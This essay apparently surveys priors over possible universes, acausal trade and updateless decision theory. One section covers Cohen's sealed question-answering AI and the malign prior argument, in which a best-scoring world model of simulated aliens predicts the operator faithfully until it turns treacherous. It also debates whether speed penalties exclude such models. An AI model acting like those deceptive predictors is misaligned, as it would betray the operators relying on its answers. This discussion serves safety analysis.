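Schmidhuber treats the speed prior as a claim about where we are likely to find ourselves. He developed the idea in a separate paper, *The Speed Prior* (2002). In its abstract, which Bruno Marchal quotes in the mailing-list message *Re: colt*, Schmidhuber predicts that our universe won't get many times older than it is now, that large-scale quantum computation won't work well, and that beta decay, a form of radioactivity, only looks random.

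The prediction about age follows from the weights of the phases. The chance that our universe lasts 2^n times longer than it has so far is at most 2^-n, provided that its later states don't take much less time to compute than its earlier ones. An infinite future gets no weight. Schmidhuber concedes that nobody can verify this prediction. The prediction about decay follows because no short, fast program produces true randomness, so some simple generator must determine when each neutron decays, perhaps linking particles that are far apart. Schmidhuber suggests that nobody has found the pattern because nobody has looked systematically, but admits that it could be very hard to find, just as the second billion binary digits of π look random although a short program computes them.

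Quantum computers offer a better test. They store information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and the obvious way to describe n qubits on an ordinary computer is to track 2^n numbers, so each extra qubit doubles the work. In the lecture, Schmidhuber argues that a universal quantum computer, the kind that could break codes, would need too many resources "in interfering parallel universes". He makes an exception for adiabatic machines, which solve problems by slowly changing a physical system, and for other machines that simulate quantum systems.

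Recent results have gone against this prediction. IBM and University of Chicago researchers (IBM, 2026) ran a computation on 70 logical qubits, which are encoded to protect against errors. The machine performed 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T-gate operations in about 15 minutes, while leading classical methods would have taken prohibitively long. The logical operations had a tenth of the error rate of the physical ones. Hughes (2026) reports in *A new record in quantum error correction* that Quantinuum's Helios processor has since reached a failure rate of 0.0005%, which suggests that reliable quantum computers may need far fewer qubits than people had thought.

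These machines are still too small to make much difference to a speed prior. Keeping track of 70 qubits through IBM's roughly 2,900 operations takes about 3 × 10^24 steps by the obvious method, which is negligible if the rest of our universe's history takes 10^120 steps. Doubling the total would take nearly 400 error-free qubits running a computation with no classical shortcut, and each further qubit would double it again. A thousand such qubits would reduce the weight of everything that happened afterwards by a factor of about 10^181. IBM's task was also to sample from a hard distribution rather than to break a code. The results show that error correction works at a scale where Schmidhuber gave reasons for pessimism, but a universe that takes little computing time could still contain the machines that exist so far.

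Even a thousand-qubit quantum computer would refute only the claim that our universe is a typical draw from a speed prior defined on a classical computer. If the weights instead express how much an agent cares about each universe, the machine would refute nothing, but the agent would have an odd reason to keep it switched off, since running it would lower our universe's weight. This penalty would disappear if the agent counted steps on a quantum computer. The choice of universal machine can therefore matter more for a speed prior than for the universal prior, because moving from a classical to a quantum machine can change a universe's weight by a factor that keeps growing as its history gets longer.

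### Can a speed prior keep simulators out?

In 2019 Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, published a design for an AI that answers questions for a human operator in a sealed room. The AI considers many models of the world, penalises each for its length and computing time, and acts on the one that scores best given its observations so far. According to the malign prior argument, the best-scoring model might be a universe of aliens who predict the operator accurately until they can gain by doing something else. Cohen argued in an online discussion that the penalty for computing time would prevent this, but Dai and Christiano disagreed.

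Cohen compared a program that runs an efficient algorithm for predicting the operator with one that computes a universe in which aliens decide to run the same algorithm and, at some point, change its output. The second program does everything the first does and more, so it is slower and should get less weight. Cohen was 75% confident that having life evolve inside the program would slow it drastically, and 97% confident that running the algorithm on a virtual machine, as the aliens would have to, at least halves its speed.

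Dai replied that the program with the aliens could be much shorter. If computing our quantum universe exactly takes exponential time on a classical machine, the models that score well will be fast approximations. Approximating a human mind well may require many special tricks. A program that predicts the operator directly has to include them all, but one that produces an intelligent agent can leave the agent to invent them. Dai compared this to programming a robot stranded on a planet without technology to reach another star. The shortest program is probably a general intelligence with a reason to go there, since a list of solutions to every problem on the way could be far longer.

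Cohen guessed that any efficient classical approximation of quantum mechanics would have a short and elegant description. Dai doubted that a general approximation exists and expected shortcuts that work only for particular things, such as minds.

Christiano put Dai's point in terms of bits. Suppose physics takes n bits to specify and a good, fast approximation takes N bits, where N is much larger. A program that encodes the approximation directly needs all N bits, but a program containing reasoners can start from n bits of physics and let them derive the approximation. In the simpler speed prior, a program that is d bits shorter can run 2^d times as long and keep the same weight. Even if the reasoners take 10^120 operations to evolve, they are worth including once they save 399 bits, or about 50 bytes. That seems a small saving to require of a program that has to imitate a human being. Schmidhuber's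 original speed prior requires only 25 bytes, because it counts the saving in length twice.

Cohen suggested another way for a program to avoid the aliens, which is to contain the laws of physics and an instruction to search for the best fast approximation to them. This would add little to the program's length. Cohen also thought that a program must be longer if it turns treacherous, but Xu's reply to the same objection about the universal prior applies here.

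Christiano objected to the first idea, arguing that a blind search would take so long that the penalty would leave it with almost no weight. A faster search would have to be clever, and Christiano asked for an example of one that no goal-directed reasoner could match in both speed and brevity. Cohen suggested that a powerful heuristic search might qualify, but didn't have a specific algorithm. Christiano later noted misreading a detail of Cohen's prior, but Cohen thought the misreading made no difference to the argument.

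How much time the aliens lose depends on the machine. Christiano suggested a program with one small flaw in its simulated physics that would let the inhabitants write code for the underlying machine and run it at full speed. Dai pointed out that some machines don't allow this. For example, the programming language C has no built-in way to run a string of text as code at the speed of an ordinary C program. Christiano agreed, but thought that a machine used to define a speed prior ought to be able to run other machines' programs without much slowdown, in which case the aliens could lose very little time.

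Raising the penalty would eventually exclude them, but might exclude every useful model first. Dai asked whether any setting would make Cohen's AI both safe and intelligent enough to answer hard questions, and how anyone could find that setting without trial and error. Dai also pointed out that the penalty applied to the computing a model used in each session and didn't grow with the number of sessions, so more accurate models would eventually outweigh the others, however slow they were. Cohen accepted this but answered that safety only required speed to count for more than brevity among equally accurate models. In the version published in 2020, Cohen replaced the prior, and the safety argument relied on how much memory the models needed.

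Christiano saw good arguments for the safety of a speed prior only in the extreme case where simplicity doesn't count at all, because that leaves no room for reasoning. One possible measure of this kind counts the parts of a circuit that produces the answer, so anything that doesn't depend on the question can be built in beforehand. He considered it an open question whether that would be enough. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, also thinks speed priors are vulnerable to simulators.

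### The partners a speed prior favours

An updateless agent that uses a speed prior should care how much computing it takes to reach a favour. A favour that takes twice as much computing to reach is worth half as much. Among universes with equally short programs, one that produces traders after 10^60 operations therefore outweighs one that needs 10^120 by a factor of 10^60. The best partners evolve early, in small universes whose laws take little computing. They also act early, predicting the agent by reasoning about its policy if building a full copy would take much longer. The agent discounts the distant future of its own universe too, because reaching it takes more computing.

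Christiano doesn't think a speed prior reflects how much we should care about what happens in different universes. An agent could use a speed prior to make predictions and another measure to weigh the consequences of its choices. It might then expect its observations to come from a universe that takes little computing time to run, while making its largest sacrifices for partners in universes that take much more.

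If the agent does weigh consequences by speed, a partner may still gain by waiting until it has more resources. Suppose a civilisation spreads through three-dimensional space at a constant speed, and its resources are proportional to the volume it occupies. When it is ten times as old, it has a thousand times the resources. If the program computes only the occupied region, the total computing has grown 10,000-fold, so the weight falls to a ten-thousandth and the weighted resources fall to a tenth. But if the program updates the same large space at every step, the total computing has grown only tenfold, and the weighted resources grow 100-fold. In that case, under a speed prior, the partner does better to wait until the space is nearly full.

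## Weighting by size: the case that resource-rich universes dominate

A partner's extra resources matter only to an agent whose values give it a use for them. Total utilitarians, who judge an outcome by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, are such agents. For them, a universe with room for a thousand times as many happy lives could be a thousand times as good. In 2014 Wei Dai argued that this might give total utilitarians a reason to care less about our universe, because it seems small.

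In Dai's example, Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the far future almost as much as the present, and Eve is an egoist who cares mainly about the near future. Neither knows how much computing our universe can support. They give a 50% chance to about 10^120 operations, roughly the current best guess, and a 50% chance to at least 3^^^3, a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns ($1 million) if the universe turns out to be small, and Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is large.

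On average, Eve gains $450,000 and Tom loses the same amount. Tom still wants the deal because he would spend the money on improving the long-term future. He comes out ahead if a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the large universe as in the small one.

Few people are pure utilitarians or pure egoists. For those unsure which moral theory is right, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed imagining a parliament in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote. Dai noticed that these delegates would make the same deal as Tom and Eve. Delegates who care about "astronomical waste", the loss of value when a universe's resources go unused, would trade their votes in a small universe for votes in a large one. Our universe now looks small, so the delegates who care little about such waste would be in charge here.

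Although nobody made this deal before the evidence came in, an updateless agent may have to act as if it had, just as it pays Omega after the coin lands heads. Dai left the question open because the conclusion is counterintuitive, updateless decision theory may be wrong, and nobody knows exactly how to apply it to human beings. Forbidding the delegates to trade also has a drawback, because a person might then choose one option when every moral theory they take seriously ranks another at least as high.

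### Reaching a richer universe

If our universe is small, we could also look for influence over larger ones. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (Dai 2018) starts from the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists. Many universes with far more computing power than ours would then contain simulations of it, and the people in some of those simulations might get out. They could exploit a flaw in the computer running them or in the psychology of whoever built it. The simulators might also release them out of kindness, or because they wanted someone to talk to. A very large universe could also contain a computation of our universe by accident, without any simulators.

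Our choices could also affect a richer universe that never simulates us, if superintelligent beings there can predict those choices by reasoning alone. Dai also considers universes with a halting oracle, a device that can always tell whether a program will eventually stop. Someone there could ask the oracle about a program that stops only if we make a certain choice, so our choice would determine the oracle's answer. No ordinary program can compute such a universe, so this kind of influence matters only to an agent whose measure includes uncomputable universes.

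Large stakes can make up for weak influence. Suppose a universe is as simple as ours but has 10^18 times the resources. Its inhabitants might devote a billionth of those resources to the agent's values, and the agent's policy changes the probability that they do by only one in a thousand. If value grows in proportion to resources, the resulting change in expected value is still a million times the value of using everything in our own universe.

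Dai would leave this to a superintelligence descended from us. It would first work out whether it should try to influence richer universes and, if so, spend some of our universe's resources looking for ones it could influence. No experiment could reveal a mistake in its reasoning about whether to try, which is one of Dai's reasons for wanting AI systems that are good at philosophy and can correct their users' errors.

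Bostrom's simulation argument concerns a different case, in which later civilisations in a universe like ours simulate their ancestors. A commenter suggested that many layers of such worlds might separate us from any much richer universe. Dai replied that an updateless agent also has copies running directly in the richer universes, and can choose its policy for their sake whatever else is running it. But a policy that uses resources to influence rich universes uses them everywhere the agent runs, including in the intermediate layers. Dai thought the agent could avoid some of this by waiting, because simulators in worlds like ours would probably run only the historically interesting periods.

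### Counting value or spreading a fixed weight

In the comments on Dai's post, Christiano questioned whether richer universes deserve so much more weight. Much of the disagreement is about how an agent adds up value within a universe. The agent can count, so that twice as many good lives are worth twice as much. Or it can give each universe a fixed weight and spread that weight over the places inside it, so that a universe's value depends on how much of the weight falls on places that contain something good.

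Suppose one universe has a million regions, of which a thousand can support minds, and another has a billion regions, of which a million can. An agent that counts habitable regions values the second universe a thousand times as much as the first. An agent that spreads a fixed weight evenly over each universe's regions values them equally, because a thousandth of each is habitable. This second agent would prefer a third universe with only a million regions, all habitable, to either of the others.

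Dai accepted that density matters more than size on the second view, but thought our universe's density would still be low. With only 10^120 operations available, more than 99% of our universe will contain nothing of value under many plausible ways of spreading the weight, so a universe that could be filled throughout would be worth over a hundred times as much.

Christiano replied that a broad mixture of measures would include many that do not use literal locations. A measure might pick out observers directly, for instance, and so give nothing to empty space. Suppose a share m of the agent's concern goes to measures like this, which treat our universe and a full one as equally valuable. The rest goes to measures based on location, under which our universe is worth a small fraction d of the full one. The full universe is then more valuable by a factor of

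1 / (m + (1 − m) × d).

This factor can't exceed 10 if m is 10%, or 2 if m is one half, however empty our universe is. Christiano argued more generally that the ratio moves towards 1 as the mixture gets broader.

The result depends on the choice of unit, though. The formula sets the full universe's value at 1 under every measure. If the agent instead sets our universe's value at 1, and d is one in a million, the full universe is worth a million under the location-based measures. With m at 10%, the average is about 900,000. Christiano thought that anyone who reached a ratio of 100 despite giving 10% probability to the universes being equal had probably made this kind of mistake about units. Dai preferred the moral parliament to averaging. Each way of spreading the weight would have its own delegates, and a large coalition of them could still regard richer universes as vastly more valuable.

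To test this, Dai proposed a thought experiment in which nobody can influence other universes and ours has an equal chance of supporting 10^120 operations or 10^(10^120). Dai estimated that more than 80% of the delegates who care about astronomical waste would consider the larger universe at least 100 times as valuable. Christiano estimated 50% or 60%.

Even if value grew only with the number of digits in the operation count, the larger universe would be worth about 8 × 10^117 times as much, far above the threshold of 100. The ratio stays below 100 only if a delegate's values level off almost completely or it uses a measure under which size hardly matters.

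Dai and Christiano disagreed more about what followed from these percentages than about the percentages themselves. Christiano thought the delegates who care about our universe were numerous enough to prevent the others from dominating. He also argued that richer universes are harder to influence, except through trade, so a multiplier of 5 would not justify a plan with a tiny chance of working. Dai did not see why the multiplier should be 5 rather than 100. Christiano added that, with enough trade, market prices would affect an agent's choices more than how much it values different universes.

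Another commenter raised a theory that multiplies total wellbeing by an exponential function of the population. If the delegates' values are added, this theory, however unlikely it is, eventually outweighs all the others as the population grows. To fix this, the commenter proposed putting the theories on a common scale before combining them, which Dai had already assumed.

### When the sum has no value

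Counting also creates a problem for an agent that is certain of its values, because the weighted sum it is supposed to maximise may not exist. Suppose a universe's program contains a number N that sets how many operations the universe can support. Adding "10^" in front of N takes three more characters, or 24 bits, which divides the universe's weight by about 17 million but raises its capacity from N to 10^N. If N starts at 10^120 and this step is repeated, each new universe adds more to the sum than the one before, so the sum grows without limit.

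The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved a general result of this kind in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). He considers an agent that chooses an input for an unknown environment. The agent gives nonzero probability to every computable environment that fits its observations. These probabilities can shrink as the programs for the environments get longer, but no faster than some computable rate. The universal prior meets this condition because a program of L bits always contributes at least 2^-L.

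The proof uses the largest output that any of the first j programs produces. As j increases, this number exceeds any given computable function of j infinitely often, for the same reason that no program can calculate the longest time that a program of each size runs before stopping. The probabilities shrink only at a computable rate, so for infinitely many j there is an environment whose utility is, in absolute value, at least one divided by its probability. Each of these environments contributes at least 1 to the sum, in absolute value, and a sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge. Expected utilities for a computable utility function therefore converge only if the function is bounded, meaning that its values stay between fixed limits.

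*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (De Blanc, 2009) extends this to agents that choose whole policies and act and observe forever. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined, and if utility has no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined. Gathering more evidence doesn't help, because infinitely many environments fit any finite record of observations.

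The later theorem assumes that the agent values only its own perceptions, which de Blanc compares to caring about your perception of your family and friends rather than about the people themselves. An updateless agent of Dai's kind cares about what happens in each program, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. De Blanc says that in such cases convergence depends on the utility function. Convergence fails if the agent simply counts operations and uses the universal prior, as the universes with ever taller towers of exponents show.

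The agent can't avoid this by comparing only the differences between policies. For each of these universes, a slightly longer program could produce inhabitants who fill it with happy minds only if the agent obliges them, and another could produce inhabitants who do so only if the agent refuses. The gains from obliging and from refusing are then both infinite, so their difference is undefined.

This resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying for. Dai was unsure whether trying to influence richer universes is the same mistake, but thought the analogy was loose, since the proposal is only to get into a position to find out what to do. One commenter suspected that people can't care about anything much larger than an exponential. With rewards of that size, you could test a mugger by asking them to control coin flips,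 because each failure would halve their credibility. About 100 failures would cancel a reward of 2^100, but cancelling a reward of 10^(10^120) would take more than 3 × 10^120 failures.

A speed prior only partly solves the problem. Suppose a universe performs one operation per step, each worth one unit, and an operation at step t has weight 2^-L / t. The first N operations then contribute 2^-L × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N), or roughly 2^-L times the natural logarithm of N. Taking the logarithm of a tower of tens removes only one level, so the sum over these universes still diverges. A penalty of 1/t² would make it converge.

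De Blanc considers bounded utility the simplest solution. Other options are to exclude some computable environments or to use a utility function that no program can compute. For example, an agent that values its perceptions by their description length has unbounded utility but finite expectations. Spreading a fixed weight over each universe also works, provided that the weights add up to a finite total and no single place can be infinitely valuable. Dai thought richer universes could still be several orders of magnitude more valuable than ours under a bounded theory, unless the bound was very low. Christiano found it rather odd to put a simple cap on the number of people who count, and doubted that such a cap explained why anyone worries about astronomical waste.

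*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) opposes bounded utility because bounding utility changes how an agent ranks even finite options. The paper keeps utility unbounded and uses hyperreal numbers, which include many different infinite values. A game could offer a 1 in 2^n chance of winning 2^n units, for every positive whole number n. Ordinary arithmetic assigns an infinite average value both to the game and to a 50% chance of playing it, but the hyperreal method makes the game itself worth more. However, the series 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... comes out as either a positive or a negative infinity, depending on an arbitrary choice in how one constructs the numbers. An agent comparing obliging with refusing could face such a series.

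Human values may be closer to bounded than to unbounded. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, observes that we would much rather be certain of having one galaxy for our goals than have a 1% chance of a hundred. Agents with such preferences have less to gain from very large universes. Others may care about what share of a universe goes to some purpose. *Universes can specialize* (2026) suggests that universes that are neither huge nor especially productive may mostly serve people who want a whole small universe used in a particular way.

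### Deferring to whoever prevails

Bostrom's main argument is about a "cosmic host", the entity or entities "whose preferences and concordats dominate at the largest scale". The host might consist of galactic civilisations, simulators, superintelligences or gods. Bostrom thinks it probably exists because there are many ways it could. For example, we may be living in a simulation, or the universe may be infinite and contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

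The host can influence places it doesn't control through the same kind of prediction that makes acausal trade possible, so anyone there who cares about what the host does elsewhere has a practical reason to follow its norms. Bostrom also gives moral reasons. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may owe their wishes some respect even if you are strong enough to close it. And if there are objective moral truths, the host is probably better at finding them than we are. Bostrom concludes that any superintelligence we build should respect the host's norms, and that the host may want us to build one.

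Whose preferences dominate depends on how much each member counts. Bostrom lists possible rules such as one vote per person, per civilisation, per joule of usable energy or per computing operation. Suppose a million civilisations have one unit of energy each, and a single rival has a billion. The million win if each civilisation gets one vote, but lose by a thousand to one if votes are proportional to energy. Bostrom warns against choosing whichever rule suits us and insisting on it, but anyone who wants to defer still has to work out which rule the host follows. In an infinite universe, counting members or energy may not show which faction prevails, just as counting can't show whether simulated copies outnumber unsimulated ones.

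The argument from moral knowledge has a similar gap. Bostrom asks why we should be more reliable than the average or most typical member of the host, but with infinitely many members, both the average and the most typical member depend on the measure.

Bostrom discusses weights in connection with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch and each branch has a weight. Suppose a fair quantum coin decides whether a simulator comes into existence, and any simulator would run vast numbers of copies of us. If only one outcome is real, there is about a 50% chance that we are simulated, assuming that our existence is not evidence for there being more observers. If both outcomes are real, simulated observers certainly exist, and even at half weight they far outweigh the unsimulated ones, so we would be much more confident that we were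 simulated. But the expected number of simulated copies if one outcome is real equals the branch-weighted number if both are. An updateless agent that sums value over the branches in proportion to their weight would therefore choose the same policy in both cases.

The choice of measure matters less if the host has only one member, such as a single simulator or god, or if all advanced civilisations come to want the same things, as Bostrom thinks possible. Changing how much each member counts would then leave the host's preferences the same. A different measure could still change how much the host's favours count, and so how much an updateless agent should give up for them.

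## Weights as preferences: the case for putting one's own world first

In December 2001, Dai suggested on the everything-list that no measure over possible universes is the right one, although people who weight universes by simplicity, computing time or size usually argue that theirs is. In his view, all possible universes exist equally, and a measure only represents how much a particular agent cares about each. If so, an agent can put nearly all its weight on its own universe, or on the Game of Life, without making a mistake.

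### A bet across two universes

Dai (2001), in *relevance of the real measure*, imagines that only two universes are possible, A with a measure of 0.9 and B with a measure of 0.1. Their histories are identical until an experiment comes out one way in A and the other way in B. Beforehand, you can bet $10 at even odds on A's result. The standard advice is to accept, because the average gain, weighted by measure, is $8. That average matters only if you care about the two universes in proportion to their measure. If you care only about B, accepting means a certain loss of $10 in the only universe that matters to you.

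Dai thinks you could reasonably refuse even if A were the only real universe, because B would still exist as a mathematical object and you could still care about what happens there. People on the list were arguing about whether the real measure was the speed prior or one that gives slow programs more weight. Dai asked why it mattered, if a person's preferences didn't have to depend on the answer.

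Finney objected that measure is tied to experience. If a physical system somewhere matches your state of mind, your chance of experiencing what happens to it next is proportional to its measure. So you will probably experience A's result, whatever you care about. Finney compared the person who cares only about B to someone in a single universe who plans only for an outcome with a 10% chance. Such planning is consistent but tends to end badly.

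Dai replied that if only one universe existed, evolution would soon eliminate such people. But if both exist, they prosper in B, where everyone who bet on A does badly, so neither group can cite the other's failure against it. Finney thought the two groups' positions were not symmetric, because each of us is more likely to encounter the high-measure universe. Dai answered that people often care about things they will never observe, as when they write wills.

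Finney and Dai also disagreed about copies. Finney suggested that if a computer runs one simulated world nine times as often as another, the inhabitants might be more likely to experience that world. Dai pointed out that the inhabitants would notice no difference, and he saw no obvious reason why they should care nine times as much. By the same reasoning, simulators who run a trillion copies of an agent gain no extra influence over it unless it cares about each copy separately. Even if a Great Programmer were running every universe on Schmidhuber's schedule, nobody would be obliged to care about universes in proportion to the speed prior.

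### The bank key and the quantum computer

A few weeks later Dai gave a more practical example. Suppose breaking a bank's encryption key is worth $4 million to you. You can build a quantum computer for $2 million or a classical computer for $3 million. The classical computer works everywhere, but the quantum computer works only in universes that require a lot of computation. If you think the speed prior is correct, you build the classical computer and make $1 million. If you think the universal prior is correct, you build the quantum computer and expect to make $2 million.

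Dai proposed instead that both kinds of universe exist, that your choice affects both, and that choosing the classical computer just means you don't care much about the slow ones. The quantum computer gains $2 million where it works and loses $2 million where it fails, so it is the better choice only if you give the slow universes more than three quarters of your concern.

In *Re: my current position*, a message of January 2002, Finney had trouble with the idea that the weights are preferences, and asked whether experiments could settle which prior is true. If you built a small quantum computer and it worked, that would favour the universal prior. But if the prior expresses what you care about, it is unclear why the computer's failure should change it.

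Dai replies that the choice of prior is a matter of preference, so no experiment can settle it, and that an observation changes only which universes you can still affect.

An agent that has adopted the speed prior wouldn't build the small quantum computer, because it cares so little about the universes where the test might succeed. If those universes have a billionth of its total weight, and a successful test would let it switch to the cheaper machine and earn an extra $1 million, the test is worth at most a tenth of a cent.

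Watching somebody else's quantum computer work wouldn't change the agent's behaviour either. Some copies of the agent in fast universes hallucinate the same experience, and the agent cares more about those universes. If one in a million of its copies in fast universes does this, the hallucinating copies have about a thousand times as much weight as the copies that see a real machine. The best policy for all of them is still to build the classical computer.

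An agent with the universal prior would run the experiment. Dai assumes that this prior gives the fast universes a small but significant weight, say a tenth. Without the experiment, the agent's best option is to build the quantum computer, which makes $1.6 million on average. With the experiment, it can build the quantum computer in slow universes and the classical one in fast universes, for an average of $1.9 million, so the experiment is worth up to $300,000. A copy that sees the experiment fail still cares about the slow universes but can no longer affect them. Its counterparts in those universes have seen it succeed and can stop considering the fast universes.

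Dai wrote this seven years before proposing updateless decision theory. Under that theory, a copy that sees the test fail can still affect the slow universes if someone there predicts its response, as in counterfactual mugging.

Dai noted that someone who reads the speed prior as a probability, as Schmidhuber does, would make the same choices as Dai's agent. That person would consider the working quantum computer improbable, while the agent would consider the universes that contain it unimportant.

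Combining the two readings carelessly might count the same evidence twice. In *Re: Parallel Universes*, a message from 2003, Dai imagines a computer printout that gives the millionth binary digit of pi as 0. The computer makes an error in 1% of the branches of the multiverse. An ordinary reasoner who sees the printout is 99% sure that the digit is 0. Someone who cares about all their copies can instead leave the probability at 50% and count how many copies a guess would affect. If the digit is 0, 99% of the copies see this printout, and if it is 1, only 1% do. Guessing 0 therefore helps 99 copies for every one it harms.

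Someone who counts copies and also raises the probability to 99% gets 9,801 to one instead. Suppose you could decline to guess, and a wrong guess did 500 times as much harm as a right guess did good. You should decline at 99 to one, but you would guess at 9,801 to one. Dai doubted that any human could reason this way in daily life.

### Why call it caring?

Dai came back to the subject in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, which compares the caring reading with three others. The weights could be beliefs about which world is real or, if all of them are, about which one you are in. Or they could measure how real each world is, as if some worlds contained more "reality fluid" than others. On any reading, it is hard to explain why the weights are these and not others. They are supposed to express complete ignorance, but a universal prior contains information about which universal machine its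 owner chose, and that information must have come from somewhere. Saying that evolution built good weights into us doesn't solve the problem, because evolution also needed weights to start from, to the extent that it works like a learner who updates on evidence.

Dai leans towards reading the weights as degrees of caring because this view best tolerates arbitrariness, since people are allowed to have arbitrary values. The drawback is that choosing the weights becomes another hard problem about values, one that may never be solved.

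*PSA*, an overview of the dispute, lists Christiano and Scott Garrabrant alongside Dai as people who treat the measure as a matter of caring. Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, made the case in 2014 through an imaginary conversation about a civilisation in the Game of Life that has invented a doomsday device. One speaker hopes the creatures survive, even after hearing that their simulation has been cancelled, because the rules of the game determine what happens to them whether or not anybody computes it. But the speaker cares much less after learning that the rules aren't those of Life and take millions of bits to write down.

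This speaker believes that simple universes matter more, not that they are more real or more likely. Either belief leads to the same behaviour. The speaker prepares mainly for simple futures, because decisions matter most there, and sees no difference between doing that and expecting those futures. The other speaker asks whether it would then be very unlikely for us to find ourselves in a simple world. Garrabrant answers that "unlikely" already presupposes a measure on worlds, which the view denies.

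Critics called it unfair to care less about people because their physics is complicated. Garrabrant replied that there are infinitely many universes of each kind, so there is no fact about which kind is more numerous and no neutral standard of fairness. One natural standard even supports the universal prior. It treats every infinite string of bits as an input to a universal machine and gives all the strings equal weight. A program of length L takes up only the first L bits, so a fraction 2^-L of the strings run it, and shorter programs therefore get more weight.

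The caring reading doesn't require weighting by simplicity. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), Matolcsi agrees with Garrabrant that nothing objective makes some versions of a person more real than others, and that whom to help more is a personal value judgement. But he finds weighting by simplicity unappealing and partly paradoxical, and instead proposes a framework called "Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care".

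### Putting one's own world first

If the weights are preferences, simple universes dominate only the decisions of agents who care about simplicity. Universe S from the opening example has a million times our universe's weight under the universal prior. An agent that multiplies our universe's weight by a billion because it is home gives S a thousandth of our weight, so it will want at least a thousand units of value in S for each unit it gives up here. An agent that gives other universes no weight will give up nothing to benefit them, however simple, fast or large they are. It will refuse trades that other agents would welcome, but it loses nothing by its own standards.

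Caring less about simulations has a similar effect. Dai mentions that if you are living both in a simulation and in a "real" world, you could decide to care less about what happens in the simulation. If an agent gives no weight to what happens inside simulations, nobody can influence it by rewarding or punishing its simulated copies, though others could still offer it something outside the simulations.

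An agent may also have a practical reason to put its own world first. Garrabrant's speaker doesn't know whether our universe or the creatures' universe is simpler, but thinks it hardly matters, because our universe is much easier to change. This reason is weaker if the creatures can predict us, since they could then make what happens in their universe depend on our choices.

An updateless agent is supposed to fix its weights before it observes anything, so it is less clear what "own world" means to it. It could favour one particular universe, specified by its laws and history. A copy that found itself in S would then have to sacrifice outcomes in S for a universe it had never seen. Alternatively, each copy could favour whichever universe it is in. The copies would then have different goals, so no single ranking of policies would match all their preferences, and a copy here and a copy in S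 would have to bargain as separate agents. An agent that fixes its weights only after learning the basic facts about its universe avoids this problem, but loses the chance to make promises it would have wanted to make earlier.

A commenter in *I like simplicity but not that much*, a LessWrong discussion from 2014, argues that our brains contain a finite amount of information, so the way we spread our care over the multiverse can't differ too much from some universal prior. But this limit is loose. If a program of K bits can compute an agent's weights, the universal prior gives each universe at least about 2^-K times the weight the agent gives it. If K is 1,000, the agent could still give a universe about 10^301 times the weight the prior does.

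The limit prevents the universal prior from neglecting anything the agent cares about, but the agent can still give no weight to universes that the universal prior ranks near the top, because a short rule such as "ignore every universe but this one" is computable.

### Can a measure be mistaken?

One commenter on Dai's 2009 post asked why, if nothing makes a prior correct, anyone should choose one under which the world "is allowed to do lots of horrible things to me". It would be more pleasant to adopt a "wishful thinking" prior and care only about worlds where everything works out.

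The reply was that people don't choose what they care about in this way, just as they don't change their values so that everything counts as infinitely good. If someone proved to you that all possible worlds are real, would you spend your savings on lottery tickets and care only about the worlds where you won? If your behaviour would hardly change, you already care about the other worlds, and probably more about simple ones. The commenter thought this was a good point but still had a worry like Finney's, which was that when you wish hard for something, you usually go on to experience failure.

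The wishful prior makes the agent indifferent to that failure without preventing it, and most people do care what happens to them when they lose. But this reply depends on what people happen to prefer, so it doesn't work against someone who really has strange preferences. *Probabilities are not the right concept* gives the case of a man who claims a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. Matolcsi feels that the man must be wrong in some important sense, and that his claim isn't like preferring chocolate to vanilla. On the caring view, you can ask whether he really prepares for Bigfoot at every door. If he doesn't, he has misdescribed his own weights. If he does, you can only say that you don't share them.

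In the 2014 LessWrong discussion, a critic made the broader complaint that suitable values can protect any theory. Someone who believes that a teapot orbits the Sun between Mars and Jupiter could claim to care most about copies of themselves whose solar systems contain one. A defender of the caring view admitted that there was no objective difference between this and caring about simplicity, but compared it to killing, which the defender said is bad from their point of view, though not because they think it is bad. The critic concluded that the caring view deserves no credit for fitting ordinary scientific practice, since almost any view could be made to fit. That seems right, although it doesn't show that an objective measure exists.

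The critic also imagined a society that disagrees about which simplicity measure to use and runs an enormous collider experiment whose result the measures disagree about. Whatever the result, the losing side could say that it never made a prediction and only discovered that it lives in a universe it cares less about. The disagreement would remain, but it might have little effect on what people did next. Unless the losers' weights were as lopsided as those of Dai's speed-prior agent, then by their own weights most of what they could still affect would be in universes where the result was genuine, so they would plan around it like everyone else.

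The defender said that if someone proved an objective measure exists, they would adopt it in place of their subjective one rather than multiply the two together. Dai had compared choosing a measure to preferring abstract art over representational art, a preference that needs no justification. But a theorem wouldn't make someone give up a taste for abstract art. A person who would abandon their weights on learning the true measure seems to be treating them at least partly as a guess about a fact. Another participant thought that if there is a true measure, no single guess about its shape deserves even a 50% chance.

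Some people worry that an agent with the wrong weights will make terrible deals. Suppose the correct measure gives our universe and S equal weight, but an agent gives S a thousand times as much. The inhabitants of S offer one unit of value there in exchange for 900 units here. The agent would count this as a net gain of 100 units at home, but it would lose 899 by the correct measure. It couldn't discover its mistake from evidence if both measures make the same predictions about everything it can observe.

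The loss of 899 units is real only if there is a correct measure. If the weights are just a description of what the agent cares about, the agent got something it wanted on terms it was glad to accept, and an observer with other preferences has no more reason to call this a mistake than to call someone else's taste in art mistaken.

Even on the caring view, an agent can be wrong about its own preferences. The commenter who thought human concern must lie near some universal prior also warned that an agent using that prior could look sensible to us but have what we would consider the wrong values. Suppose a person cares equally about our universe and S but adopts the universal prior because it seems scientific. They would then give up almost a million units here for one unit in S. Nothing they observed in either universe would reveal the error, because it concerns what they value.

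## Trade between universes with unequal weights

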